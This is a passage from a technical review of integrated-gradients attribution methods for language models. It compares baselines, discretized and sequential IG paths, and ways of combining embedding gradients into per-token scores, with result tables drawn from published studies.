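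The log-odds results are less reliable than the others. Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline, so its results should be the same in both sets of runs. But its log-odds for BERT on SST-2 were −0.454 in the padding runs and −0.263 in the mask runs. The log-odds test must have changed, perhaps because it replaced words with the baseline token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for gradient times input stayed the same, at 0.092 and 0.439, so those two measures allow a fairer comparison. They could still favour the mask baseline if the tests always replaced words with mask tokens.

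Sinha Roy and Kundu applied the near-zero condition and measured a model's output on baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The mask baseline comes closer to zero at every length, although neither baseline is close for a single token. Sinha Roy and Kundu do not say which model produced these figures, and values above 1 cannot be probabilities. Even a value of exactly zero would only make the scores easier to read as shares of the output, without showing that they reflect what the output depends on.

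Aghababaei and colleagues had the opposite preference for BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that gives a text a positive or negative score for agency (an orientation towards goals and achieving them). They compared zero, mask, padding and mean baselines on tweets, sentences from IMDB reviews, and stories about verbal aggression, using 300 steps. The differences were small, but mask was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and was also the worst on sufficiency over part of the range. The other three performed about equally. They chose the zero baseline mainly because it gave model outputs closest to zero at most text lengths.

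The mask baseline had the smallest approximation error in that study. This error is the convergence delta divided by the required total, so it measures how well the sum approximates the integral. A baseline can have a small error and still rank the words poorly.

The output each study explained and the measure it used are the more likely sources of the disagreement. Enguehard explained sentiment predictions, while Aghababaei and colleagues explained a signed score, ranked words by the absolute size of their attributions, and treated rises and falls in the output the same way. The type of text is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both studies used IMDB, though one used whole reviews and the other used sentences. The architecture doesn't explain it either, because Enguehard found mask better than padding on RoBERTa as well.

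An experiment by Bastings and colleagues shows how much the choice of output F can matter on its own. They added special tokens to the training data that determined the label, alone or in combination, and measured how many of these tokens each method ranked at the top, which they call precision. On BERT, with the logit as F, the mask baseline did at least as well as the zero baseline in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. With the same model, texts and measure, but with the probability as F and 100 steps, it did worse than zero in six of the nine.

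One plausible reason is that a probability changes fastest near 0.5, so the steps where the classifier's output is near 0.5 contribute more to the scores. Those steps lie at different points on the paths from different baselines. The figures come from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

The kind of model also matters. On their LSTM, using logits and a rule that depended on two tokens, the unknown-word baseline scored higher than the zero baseline on SST-2 (0.87 vs. 0.72) but lower on the toxicity data (0.71 vs. 0.95).

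These results support using mask tokens rather than padding as the baseline when explaining the logit of a BERT-like classifier, but not a general ranking of baselines. For other outputs, it is better to compute scores from two baselines and put little weight on words whose scores change sign or rank between them.

### Zero baselines in decoder-only models

Decoder-only models, such as GPT and most current chat models, learn to predict each token from the ones before it and usually have no mask token. Enguehard recommends padding for GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zero for decoder-only models. But GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers usually reuse its end-of-text token. The model has learned that this token marks the end of a document, so it is not a neutral substitute for a missing word.

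The zero vector is always available, but it has a problem in models with RMSNorm. The following is a derivation, not a measurement. Without its learned scaling factors, RMSNorm computes

N(x) = x / √(r² + ε)

where r is the root mean square of the entries of x. On the path from a zero baseline, the embedding at position α is αx, so

N(αx) = αx / √(α²r² + ε)

As long as αr is much larger than √ε, the α in the numerator and the α in the denominator cancel, and the result is close to x/r. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the size of the normalized vector, as a fraction of x/r, is:

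| α | r = 1 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.196 |
| 0.001 | 0.707 | 0.020 |

Halfway along the path, the word still reaches the first attention block at more than 99% of full strength in both cases. It fades only when α falls to around √ε/r, which is 0.001 for r = 1 and 0.05 for r = 0.02. Because IG scales all the tokens together, this applies to the whole text.

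An ordinary number of steps can miss almost all of the change. Suppose r = 1 and the output is the fraction in the table, so the scores should add up to 1. With 50 steps, the first gradient is taken at α = 0.02, where the fraction is already 0.999, and the scores add up to about 0.003. With 1,000 steps, they add up to about 0.51. Including the starting point makes the error worse, because the slope at α = 0 is 1/√ε = 1,000, and with 50 steps this point alone adds 20 to the sum. The convergence delta would expose all of these errors.

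In a real model, the effect is less extreme because the skip connection carries αx around the first block without normalizing it. Later layers therefore receive a mixture in which the original embedding shrinks in proportion to α. The size of the distortion depends on how large the embedding is compared with the first block's output.

A baseline that points in a different direction from the word avoids the sudden jump. On the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) points halfway between the two, so the normalized vector turns gradually from one to the other.

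Results for BERT are consistent with the derivation, although BERT uses LayerNorm, which also cancels a change of scale. If scaling the input leaves the normalized vector unchanged, the gradients along the path differ from the final gradient only by a positive factor that is nearly the same for all tokens. IG from zero should then rank tokens in the same order as gradient times input. Bastings and colleagues found that the two methods had identical precision on BERT in all nine settings, with both logits and probabilities. Precision differed on the LSTM, which has no such normalization. In one case it was 0.67 for IG and 0.35 for gradient times input.

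This match is not proof. The derivation implies identical rankings if the path scales the whole sum of word, position and segment embeddings that BERT normalizes. It does not imply them if the path scales only the word embedding, because the position and segment embeddings then stay at full size.

### A mask baseline in a model trained on masks

Madsen and colleagues use a baseline that the model learns during training. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens, with the share of masked tokens varying randomly from almost none to almost all. They compute IG from the mask embedding because, they argue, the model has learned to treat it as "no information at this position". In their view, ordinary next-token training provides no equivalent, and models trained that way never learn to treat zero or padding embeddings as missing information.

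Nearly complete masking is routine for Steerling-8B, which is a good argument for using a fully masked text as its baseline. Such a text is unusual for BERT, whose pre-training hides no more than 15% of the tokens.

The argument does not cover the path from the baseline to the input. Training uses only whole masks and whole tokens, never an embedding 40% of the way from the mask to "good", although Madsen and colleagues write that the path runs through "states the model was trained on". The mask baseline shares this weakness with the other baselines.

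Replacing a token with a mask and recording the change in the logit avoids IG's intermediate points. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as this change, then use IG to compute their scores. Measuring the change directly provides a check on the IG scores and takes one extra run of the model per token, which is practical for a short prompt.

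## Integration paths made for text: discretized and sequential integrated gradients

The baseline determines where IG's path starts, but not the route it takes to the input. One criticism of using a straight line for text is that its points lie far from the embeddings of real words. Discretized IG (DIG), by Sanyal and Ren, bends the path to address this. Another criticism is that a straight line moves every word between the baseline and the input at the same time, so Sequential IG (SIG), by Enguehard, moves one word at a time.

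### The two complaints

A point such as (0.25, 0.6), halfway between "good" and a zero baseline, is probably not the embedding of any word. Sanyal and Ren argue that a model's gradients at such points may not accurately reflect how it processes text. IG gives those gradients as much weight as the gradient at the input.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show the danger with a function of two numbers. They moved a bump in the function's output around a circle and recorded the scores at one fixed input far from the bump. IG's scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line between the baseline and the input, although the function near the input had not changed. Completeness does not prevent this, because it fixes only the sum of the two scores.

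Liu and colleagues found a similar distortion in language models. When they used IG from a zero baseline to explain a LLaMA model's prediction of a political label, the earliest tokens got disproportionately high scores. This hid the role of "Columbia", which they considered the decisive word in the prompt. They attribute the distortion to the part of the path near zero, where attention sinks distort the gradients. An attention sink is a token, usually one of the first, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. This is a single example, but it is consistent with IG's weak results in most of their tests.

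Points between word embeddings can be meaningful to a model, though. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that language models treated a mixture of the embeddings for "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and that whether they answered that it meows depended on where the mixture lay between the two. This gives some support to a straight-line path between related words. But IG's path usually runs from a word to a zero, padding or mask embedding, and it is much less clear how a model should interpret a point halfway between "good" and padding.

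The second complaint, which Enguehard raises, is that IG changes all the words at once, so the combined text may mean something quite different from the original, or nothing at all. Halfway along the path for "the movie was good", all four word embeddings are halfway to the baseline, so the gradient for "good" is computed with "movie" altered too. This would remain a problem even if every point on the path were a real word.

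### How discretized IG builds its path

DIG starts at the word and works back to the baseline, which is the padding embedding in Sanyal and Ren's experiments. For each word, the procedure is:

1. Look up the K vocabulary entries whose embeddings are closest to the current word's embedding.
2. Choose one of these neighbours as the anchor.
3. Check each dimension of the anchor's embedding. If its value lies between the word's value and the baseline's value, keep it. Otherwise, replace it with a value 1/m of the way from the word to the baseline, where m is the number of points on the path.
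4. Use the adjusted embedding as the next point on the path, and repeat the search from the anchor.

The third step makes the path monotonic, so no dimension reverses direction between the word and the baseline. There are two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy adjusts every neighbour first and picks the one that moved least. MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range.

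The two rules can disagree. Take "good" at (0.5, 1.2), a baseline of zeros and m = 10, so that a replaced value becomes 0.45 in the first dimension or 1.08 in the second:

| Neighbour | Embedding | Dimensions in range | After adjustment | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "decent" | (0.52, 1.22) | 0 | (0.45, 1.08) | 0.16 |
| "fine" | (0.40, 1.30) | 1 | (0.40, 1.08) | 0.22 |

Greedy chooses "decent" and MaxCount chooses "fine". Since "decent" has no dimension in range, the adjustment replaces both of its values, giving exactly the point IG would have used on its straight line. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so some will usually be in range, but the adjustment still pulls the path away from real words and back towards the line.

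Once every word has its path, DIG multiplies the gradient at each point by the move to the next point and adds up the products:

DIGᵢ ≈ Σₖ gᵢ(xᵏ) · (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

Here xᵏ is the whole text with every word at its k-th point. The words therefore still move together, so DIG does not address the second complaint.

To measure how far a path strays from the vocabulary, Sanyal and Ren defined the word-approximation error. For a word w whose path has the points w¹, …, wᵐ, it is

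WAE(w) = (1/m) Σₖ min over v of dist(wᵏ, v)

where v ranges over all embeddings in the vocabulary. The error for a sentence is the average over its words. A path made only of real word embeddings would have an error of zero.

### What the DIG experiments found

Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, which gives nine combinations of model and dataset. They used all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 and 2,000 reviews from each of the other two, and altered the top 20% of words. They report that DIG did better than the other gradient methods in eight of the nine. Three of the combinations show the range of results:

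| Model and dataset | Method | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Word-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | IG | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.344 |
| | Greedy | −1.222 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.229 |
| | MaxCount | −1.259 | 0.307 | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| BERT, SST-2 | IG | −0.670 | 0.237 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| | Greedy | −0.879 | 0.292 | 0.374 | 0.249 |
| | MaxCount | −0.777 | 0.272 | 0.377 | 0.173 |
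| RoBERTa, IMDB | IG | −0.733 | 0.226 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| | Greedy | −0.683 | 0.198 | 0.100 | 0.484 |
| | MaxCount | −0.470 | 0.121 | 0.213 | 0.470 |

"Eight of nine" slightly overstates DIG's results. On Rotten Tomatoes with RoBERTa, IG was ahead on comprehensiveness, 0.149 to 0.148. With BERT, plain gradient times input had better sufficiency than both versions of DIG on all three datasets. But DIG's improvement over IG was large for DistilBERT and BERT, and log-odds improved for both models on every dataset.

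It is less clear that DIG improved the scores by staying close to real words. With BERT, on every dataset, MaxCount's paths were much closer to words than Greedy's, but MaxCount did worse on all three measures. With RoBERTa on IMDB, DIG cut the word-approximation error by about a third, but the scores got worse. The correlation between log-odds and word-approximation error averaged 0.32 across nine correlations, each calculated from only three methods (IG, Greedy and MaxCount). Sanyal and Ren call the relationship weak and draw no causal conclusion from it.

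Sanyal and Ren also replaced the search for an anchor with a random choice. On IMDB with DistilBERT, log-odds were −0.446 for IG, −0.834 with anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, −0.854 with random neighbours, and −0.878 for the best version of DIG. Random anchors from the whole vocabulary produced about 90% of DIG's improvement over IG. On Rotten Tomatoes they produced about 65%, and did slightly better than random neighbours. Sanyal and Ren take this as evidence that closeness to any word helps. It is equally plausible that something else about the bent path helps, since a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is usually far from the input word.

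Annotators also ranked DIG significantly better than IG on each of two datasets. For 50 sentences from each dataset, they ranked the highlights produced by DIG, IG and a third method by how well the highlights justified the model's label. These rankings measure how convincing the highlights look to people, and a model may have relied on words that no annotator would have picked.

### Uniform DIG and the effect of the baseline

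Sinha Roy and Kundu suspected that DIG's search could drift because each anchor depends on the one before it. Their method, Uniform DIG, places evenly spaced points on IG's straight line and searches for words near each one. It chooses among these words with the Greedy or MaxCount strategy and adjusts the dimensions as DIG does. It also uses the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token.

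They tested BERT and DistilBERT on the same three sentiment datasets, using about 650 reviews from IMDB. Uniform DIG had the best log-odds for all six combinations of model and dataset, but IG had better sufficiency on Rotten Tomatoes for both models. They also tested a BERT model that answers questions by marking the start and end of the answer in a passage. On 950 SQuAD questions, removing the top half of the tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.742 for Uniform DIG, 0.732 for IG and 0.724 for DIG when explaining the start of the answer. DIG's advantage over IG did not carry over to this task, where it did worse on both measures for both the start and the end.

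The sentiment comparison has a serious flaw. Uniform DIG used the mask baseline, while the IG figures for SST-2 match those that Sanyal and Ren published for padding to the last digit. Two things changed at once, the path and the baseline. Enguehard ran IG and DIG with the mask baseline, which makes it possible to separate the two. These are the results for DistilBERT on SST-2:

| Method | Baseline | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Reported by |
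|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Padding | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 | Sinha Roy and Kundu |
| DIG | Padding | −1.229 | 0.301 | 0.238 | Sinha Roy and Kundu |
| Uniform DIG | Mask | −1.653 | 0.389 | 0.165 | Sinha Roy and Kundu |
| DIG | Mask | −1.69 | 0.384 | 0.167 | Enguehard |
| IG | Mask | −1.96 | 0.445 | 0.151 | Enguehard |

Comparing figures across studies is risky, but the two studies report nearly the same comprehensiveness for IG with padding (0.248 and 0.251). With the mask baseline, DIG and Uniform DIG score almost the same, so the even spacing seems to have added very little on this model and dataset. Plain IG did better than both.

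In Enguehard's experiments, plain IG with a mask baseline beat DIG in 26 of 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three measures). The exception was sufficiency for BERT on SST-2, where DIG scored 0.345 and IG scored 0.352 (lower is better). Each comparison used the same test for both methods, so a change in the test between the padding and mask experiments can't explain why IG did better.

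Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. That seems right, because bending the path helped only with the padding baseline. If gradients at points far from words were the main problem, it should have helped with either baseline. This suggests that the bent path was compensating for a poor baseline. DIG's settings may also partly explain the result, since Sanyal and Ren chose the neighbourhood size and number of points with padding in mind. This evidence comes only from encoders applied to film reviews, so it doesn't show how a bent path would affect the distortion near zero that Liu and colleagues saw in LLaMA.

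### What completeness requires of a path

Every path above satisfies completeness, and so does almost any other. The chain-rule argument for the straight line works just as well for a path γ(t) that runs from the baseline b at t = 0 to the input x at t = 1. It gives

F(x) − F(b) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ γᵢ′(t) · gᵢ(γ(t)) dt

Each term of the sum is one token's score. For the equation to hold, the path must be continuous and smooth apart from a limited number of corners, but it need not be straight or near real words. Murphy and Shrestha state more generally that completeness is a property of the path integral, not of the space that contains the path.

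In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) prove the same result piece by piece for a path made of straight pieces. Suppose the output is 0.50 at the baseline, 0.62 at a corner and 0.95 at the input. The first piece accounts for 0.12 and the second for 0.33. Their total is 0.45, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, and it would be the same whatever the output at the corner.

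Enguehard points out that DIG's sum approximates the integral even when the path is not monotonic. Each term multiplies a gradient by the step taken along the path, and a backward step has the opposite sign. Sanyal and Ren required monotonic paths because they believed the sum would not approximate the integral otherwise.

Monotonicity does secure two other things. The first concerns signs. Take F = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). For inputs that aren't negative, this output never falls when either input rises. Three paths between the same endpoints give:

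| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) → (2, 0) → (2, 1) → (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

On the last path, x₁ overshoots its final value, and moving back lowers the output by 1. This gives x₁ a negative score even though it can only raise the output. This cannot happen on a monotonic path.

Second, a value that is the same in the baseline and the input can't change along a monotonic path, so it scores zero. On other paths it could change and then return, and get a nonzero score. Niwarthana and colleagues had to add a rule to their method to prevent this.

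Both guarantees are less useful for text than they appear. They apply to single embedding dimensions, but readers want scores for words. They also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating every embedding in the table and undoing the rotation in the next layer would leave the model's outputs unchanged. IG's token scores would also stay the same, because rotation preserves dot products. But different dimensions would be "in range", so DIG could choose different anchors and give different scores. Sanyal and Ren state that DIG satisfies implementation invariance, but this is true only if the networks being compared share the same embeddings.

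More steps reduce the convergence delta for IG, but Sanyal and Ren found the opposite for DIG, using DistilBERT on SST-2 and measuring the delta as a percentage:

| Points on the path | IG | DIG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Adding points to DIG adds anchors, which makes the path longer and changes its route. Reducing the error without changing the route requires inserting points between the existing ones. Doing this three times lowered DIG's error at 30 points from 4.9% to 1.9%, but log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181. The more accurate version still did better than IG with padding.

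Sinha Roy and Kundu report much larger errors. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, the median error was 33% for DIG and 25% for Uniform DIG. On IMDB with BERT, it was 110% and 15%. The gap between 4.9% and 33% for the same method, model and dataset is hard to explain from the two papers. One should check the convergence delta before treating DIG scores as shares of the output. Most of the errors that Sinha Roy and Kundu measured, including those of their own method, are far above Sundararajan and colleagues' usual 5% tolerance.

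### Sequential IG moves one word at a time

Enguehard's answer to the second complaint is to keep the rest of the text intact. For token i, SIG uses a baseline x̄ⁱ that is identical to the input except at position i, which holds the mask token. It then runs ordinary IG between x̄ⁱ and x:

SIGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) dα

where bᵢ is the mask embedding. For "the movie was good", SIG scores "good" on a path from "the movie was [mask]" to the full sentence. It repeats the procedure with a new path for each of the other words and finally divides all the scores by the length of the vector that they form.

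Each of these paths has its own completeness equation. Only token i moves, so only token i contributes to the change in output, and

SIGᵢ = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

before the final division. Enguehard gives this equation as SIG's form of completeness. But the right-hand side is the change in output when token i alone is masked, which is occlusion. The final division uses the same positive number for every token, so it doesn't affect their order. With an exact integral, SIG therefore ranks the tokens exactly as occlusion with a mask token does.

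This makes it hard to see what the integration is for. Running the model once with a word masked gives the exact total, while SIG computes 10 or 50 gradients per word to estimate it. The gradients also give a separate value for each embedding dimension, which occlusion can't. Those values would matter if they were combined into a single score in some way other than adding them up, but Enguehard adds them up. The published comparison omits occlusion, although it would have been the natural check.

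### Two words that need each other, and two that don't

With a separate path for each token, the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the difference between the model's output for the original text and its output for a fully masked text. Niwarthana and colleagues prove this for models of genetic variants, where methods that score one variant at a time are common. The separate differences are guaranteed to add up only if the model is additive, meaning that each input contributes the same amount whatever the others are.

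Three small functions make the difference from IG visible. In each, the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1:

| Function | IG scores | SIG scores | Sum of the SIG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

For the product, IG moves both inputs together, so both equal α at position α on the path. The gradient for each is then α, which averages 1/2. SIG holds x₂ at 1 while x₁ moves, so the gradient for x₁ is 1 along the whole path and x₁ scores 1. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 1.

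The minimum is the saturating function on which occlusion failed earlier. SIG gives each input a score of 0 for the same reason, because the output is already at its maximum when the other input is held at 1.

A phrase such as "not bad" may resemble the product, since the model's output depends on having both words. The earlier review with "superb" and "excellent" may resemble the minimum, so SIG could give both words a score near zero. IG avoids that mistake but gives the same scores in all three cases, so scores of 1/2 and 1/2 don't show whether removing one word would halve the output, reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged. SIG scores do show this, for one removal at a time.

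Both methods treat the two inputs alike in these examples. Enguehard claims that SIG can break this symmetry and gives as a counterexample any model with F(x₁, x₂) = F(x₂, x₁) and two identical words. The counterexample doesn't work, because if both words are a, the two scores are F(a, a) − F(mask, a) and F(a, a) − F(a, mask), which are equal when the model is symmetric.

### How SIG does in tests

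With the padding baseline, SIG beat IG in all 27 of Enguehard's comparisons. With the mask baseline it won 23, some by a wide margin. For BERT on IMDB, log-odds were −2.12 for SIG and −1.58 for IG. It lost the other four:

| Dataset and model | Measure | IG | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | Log-odds | −0.540 | −0.533 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | Comprehensiveness | 0.341 | 0.331 |
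| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | Sufficiency | 0.242 | 0.251 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness | 0.441 | 0.404 |

Most of these losses are small. Elsewhere, using more steps for IG did not close the gap with SIG. With BERT on SST-2, going from 50 to 250 steps raised IG's comprehensiveness from 0.345 to 0.352, while SIG reached 0.373 with ten steps per word.

SIG also depended less on the baseline than IG did. Its comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on SST-2 was 0.473 with the mask baseline and 0.466 with the padding baseline. Most of the results support Enguehard's description of the method as robust across the two baselines, but for RoBERTa on IMDB, comprehensiveness was 0.404 with mask and 0.291 with padding.

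Enguehard takes these results to suggest that interpolated sentences should keep a meaning close to the original. A simpler explanation for at least part of SIG's lead is that SIG scores each word by how much the output changes when that word is masked, and the tests mask the top-scored words and measure the same kind of change. In a text of five tokens, the top 20% is a single token. If the test uses the same replacement and the same output as SIG, the token with the highest exact SIG score is the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can beat SIG on comprehensiveness. In longer texts the test removes several words at once, so SIG is no longer guaranteed an advantage, and redundant words can even put it at a disadvantage.

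An independent test by Aghababaei and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared IG and SIG on BERTAgent, their RoBERTa-based model for agency, and did not find the improvement they expected from SIG, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to ten tokens, where the top 20% is one or two tokens. The comparison is not quite even, because on the longer texts they used only 50 steps for SIG and 300 for IG, and they used a zero baseline for both. They left out DIG because Sanyal and Ren's own results for RoBERTa showed no consistent gain over IG.

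Liu and colleagues' results contain another hint that the outcome of an erasure test depends on what replaces the tokens. With the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on German–English translation, IG from a zero baseline beat gradient times input when the test replaced tokens with zero vectors (an average change in log-probability of −1.34 versus −1.17). When the test used padding embeddings instead, the two were level, at −0.42 and −0.43. In most of the other 11 combinations of model and dataset, IG got no such lead from the zero vectors. Still, a method's win on an erasure test should count for less when the method and the test blank out words in the same way.

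### Keeping one path but choosing better points

SIG uses a separate path for each word, so its scores no longer add up to the total change in the model's output. A compromise is to restore the words one at a time, starting from a fully masked text and keeping each restored word in place. The steps then form one continuous path, and completeness holds again. Enguehard suggests something close to this for generative models such as GPT-2, with the earlier tokens fixed and the later ones masked. However, the scores depend on the order. Restoring x₁ first gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0 and 1 for x₁ · x₂, but 1 and 0 for min(x₁ + x₂, 1). A left-to-right order is natural for a model that reads from left to right, but it would still give "superb" all the credit and a later "excellent" none.

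Murphy and Shrestha replace the single points on the path with random draws. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts from a broad distribution over inputs and gradually narrows it around the actual input, attributing the change in the model's average output along the way. In the experiment with the moving bump, its scores changed, but less than IG's. For tables of data, it draws each value from those in the training set and shifts the weights towards the observed value. If it drew tokens the same way, the model would process only real tokens. Murphy and Shrestha tested only images and tables, where the values have a natural order, and a version for text would need a measure of which tokens are similar.

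Even then, the combinations of tokens could be nonsense, which was Enguehard's complaint about DIG. Niwarthana and colleagues make the same criticism of DIG in genetics, where a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant and the model looks up an embedding for each count, much like a vocabulary with three entries. They instead use real people as the intermediate points on the path. They link each person in the training data to those with the most similar genotypes, find the shortest route from a healthy person to the patient, and integrate along straight lines between neighbours on that route. In a model that classifies Parkinson's disease, their scores were more faithful than those of IG and DIG under both tests they used.

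The equivalent for text would be a chain of real sentences, each differing from the last in a few words. Niwarthana and colleagues give a check for whether such a chain is worth looking for, which compares the distance from the input to its nearest neighbour in the data with the distance from the input to the baseline. If the two distances are similar, the data contains few useful points between the input and the baseline, and the path is close to a direct one. Two 200-word film reviews almost never differ in only a few places, so most reviews would probably fail this check. Short commands or filled-in templates, where thousands of examples share the same frame, are more likely to pass.

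## Reducing an embedding's many numbers to one score per token

IG returns one number for every dimension of every token's embedding, whatever path it follows, and so do the simpler gradient methods. The standard BERT model's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a 20-token sentence gets 15,360 numbers, but a reader wants 20, one per token. The formula used to combine each token's 768 numbers into one score can change which token ranks first.

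### Five formulas and two tokens

Here gᵢₖ is the k-th entry of the gradient at token i, and xᵢₖ is the k-th entry of its embedding. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists four main ways to get one score per token: the dot product, the mean, the L1 norm and the L2 norm. A fifth, the product norm, takes the L2 norm of the d products gᵢₖxᵢₖ instead of their sum.

| Reduction | Formula | What it measures | Keeps the sign |
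|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Σₖ gᵢₖxᵢₖ | Estimated contribution of the embedding, compared with a zero vector | Yes |
| Mean gradient | (1/d) Σₖ gᵢₖ | Response to raising every entry by the same small amount | Yes |
| L1 norm | Σₖ \|gᵢₖ\| | Largest response when each entry can move up or down by the same small amount | No |
| L2 norm | √(Σₖ gᵢₖ²) | Largest response to a small move of fixed length | No |
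| Product norm | √(Σₖ (gᵢₖxᵢₖ)²) | Sensitivity to small percentage changes in the entries | No |

Suppose token A has the gradient (3, −4) and the embedding (4, 3), and token B has the gradient (1, 0) and the embedding (2, 5):

| Reduction | Token A | Token B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0 | 2 | B |
| Mean gradient | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| L1 norm | 7 | 1 | A |
| L2 norm | 5 | 1 | A |
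| Product norm | 17.0 | 2 | A |

A's dot product is zero because its two products, 12 and −12, cancel. If the model is linear, this zero correctly indicates that replacing A's embedding with zeros would leave the output unchanged. But replacing A with a word whose embedding is (1, 3) would lower the output by 9. The norms reflect this sensitivity, but not whether a particular swap would raise or lower the output.

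Only the sum preserves completeness directly. For example, suppose a linear model with no constant term has two tokens, A and B, as its only inputs, and IG from a zero baseline returns 12 and −12 for A, and 2 and 0 for B. Summing each token's values gives scores of 0 and 2, which add up to the model's output of 2. Averaging gives 0 and 1, which keeps the ranking but makes the total too small by a factor of d (here 2). Taking norms gives about 17 and 2, and their total of 19 has no relation to the output. Applying a norm to IG therefore loses both the signs and completeness, which was the main argument for IG.

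The one-hot view from the first section avoids the choice of how to combine the numbers for gradient times input. As *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) notes, a one-hot vector has a single nonzero entry, so only one product per token can be nonzero, and that product is the dot product above. The plain gradient still has one value for every vocabulary entry, and the paper combines these values with an L2 norm. This score differs from the L2 norm over embedding dimensions because it also depends on the embeddings of all the words that are not in the text.

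Like DIG's paths, the product norm, the L1 norm and the mean depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate both of A's vectors so that its embedding becomes (5, 0), its gradient becomes (0, −5). The dot product and the gradient's L2 norm stay the same, but the product norm falls from 17 to 0.

### The length of the embedding

The dot product equals the norm of the gradient times the norm of the embedding times the cosine of the angle between them. If the gradient stays fixed, doubling the embedding doubles the dot product and the product norm but leaves the gradient's norm unchanged.

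*NormXLogit* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Oyama and colleagues that rarer tokens tend to have longer embeddings, and uses that length as a sign of importance. A rare name can therefore get a high score from gradient times input partly because it is rare. That may be reasonable if rare words carry more information, but a word's embedding length is the same in every sentence and for every class, so it can't show how the model used the word in a particular sentence.

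The gradient's norm can also depend on the vector's length. In a model that normalizes its input vectors, as BERT does, doubling a vector halves the gradient there, so the gradient norm gives longer vectors lower scores. For example, the earlier function x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) has the same output at (3, 4) and (6, 8), but its gradient norm is 0.16 at the first point and 0.08 at the second. The product norm is 0.54 at both points, so it may be the fairer measure for such models. In BERT, this holds exactly only for the summed vector that the model normalizes, not for the word's embedding alone.

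### What comparisons have found

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared the mean and the L2 norm on BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. They trained five copies of each model on each of three datasets: film reviews, tweets and e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured how highly the scores ranked the words people had marked as important. They also masked tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the performance curve, which is lower when performance falls sooner.

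Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, made the same comparison on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, trained for a task similar to e-SNLI's. In their main test, they explained the model's predictions for an English text and its translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, then correlated the scores of matching words. This test doesn't require removing words from the model's input.

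These results are for gradient times input. "Mean" here is the mean of the products, which ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does.

| Study | Measure | Model | Mean | Product norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Agreement with people, e-SNLI | BERT | 0.356 | 0.624 |
| | | CNN | 0.435 | 0.580 |
| | | LSTM | 0.364 | 0.511 |
| | Masking, e-SNLI (lower is better) | BERT | 56.98 | 37.05 |
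| | | CNN | 47.06 | 31.55 |
| | | LSTM | 49.52 | 37.95 |
| Zaman and Belinkov | Correlation across languages | mBERT, XLM-R | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| | Comprehensiveness | mBERT, XLM-R | 0.295 | 0.315 |
| | Sufficiency (lower is better) | mBERT, XLM-R | 0.281 | 0.248 |
| | Agreement with people, e-SNLI | BERT | 0.395 | 0.651 |

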